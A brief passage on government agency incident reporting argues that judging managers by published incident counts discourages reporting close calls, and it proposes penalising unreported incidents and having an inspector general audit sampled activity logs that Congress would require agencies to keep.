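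Judging managers by the published incident count would lead their staff to stop reporting close calls. It would be better to penalise an agency for an incident it failed to report than for one it reported. An inspector general could look for unreported incidents by comparing a random sample of activity logs with the published count, but only if Congress required agencies to keep the logs.
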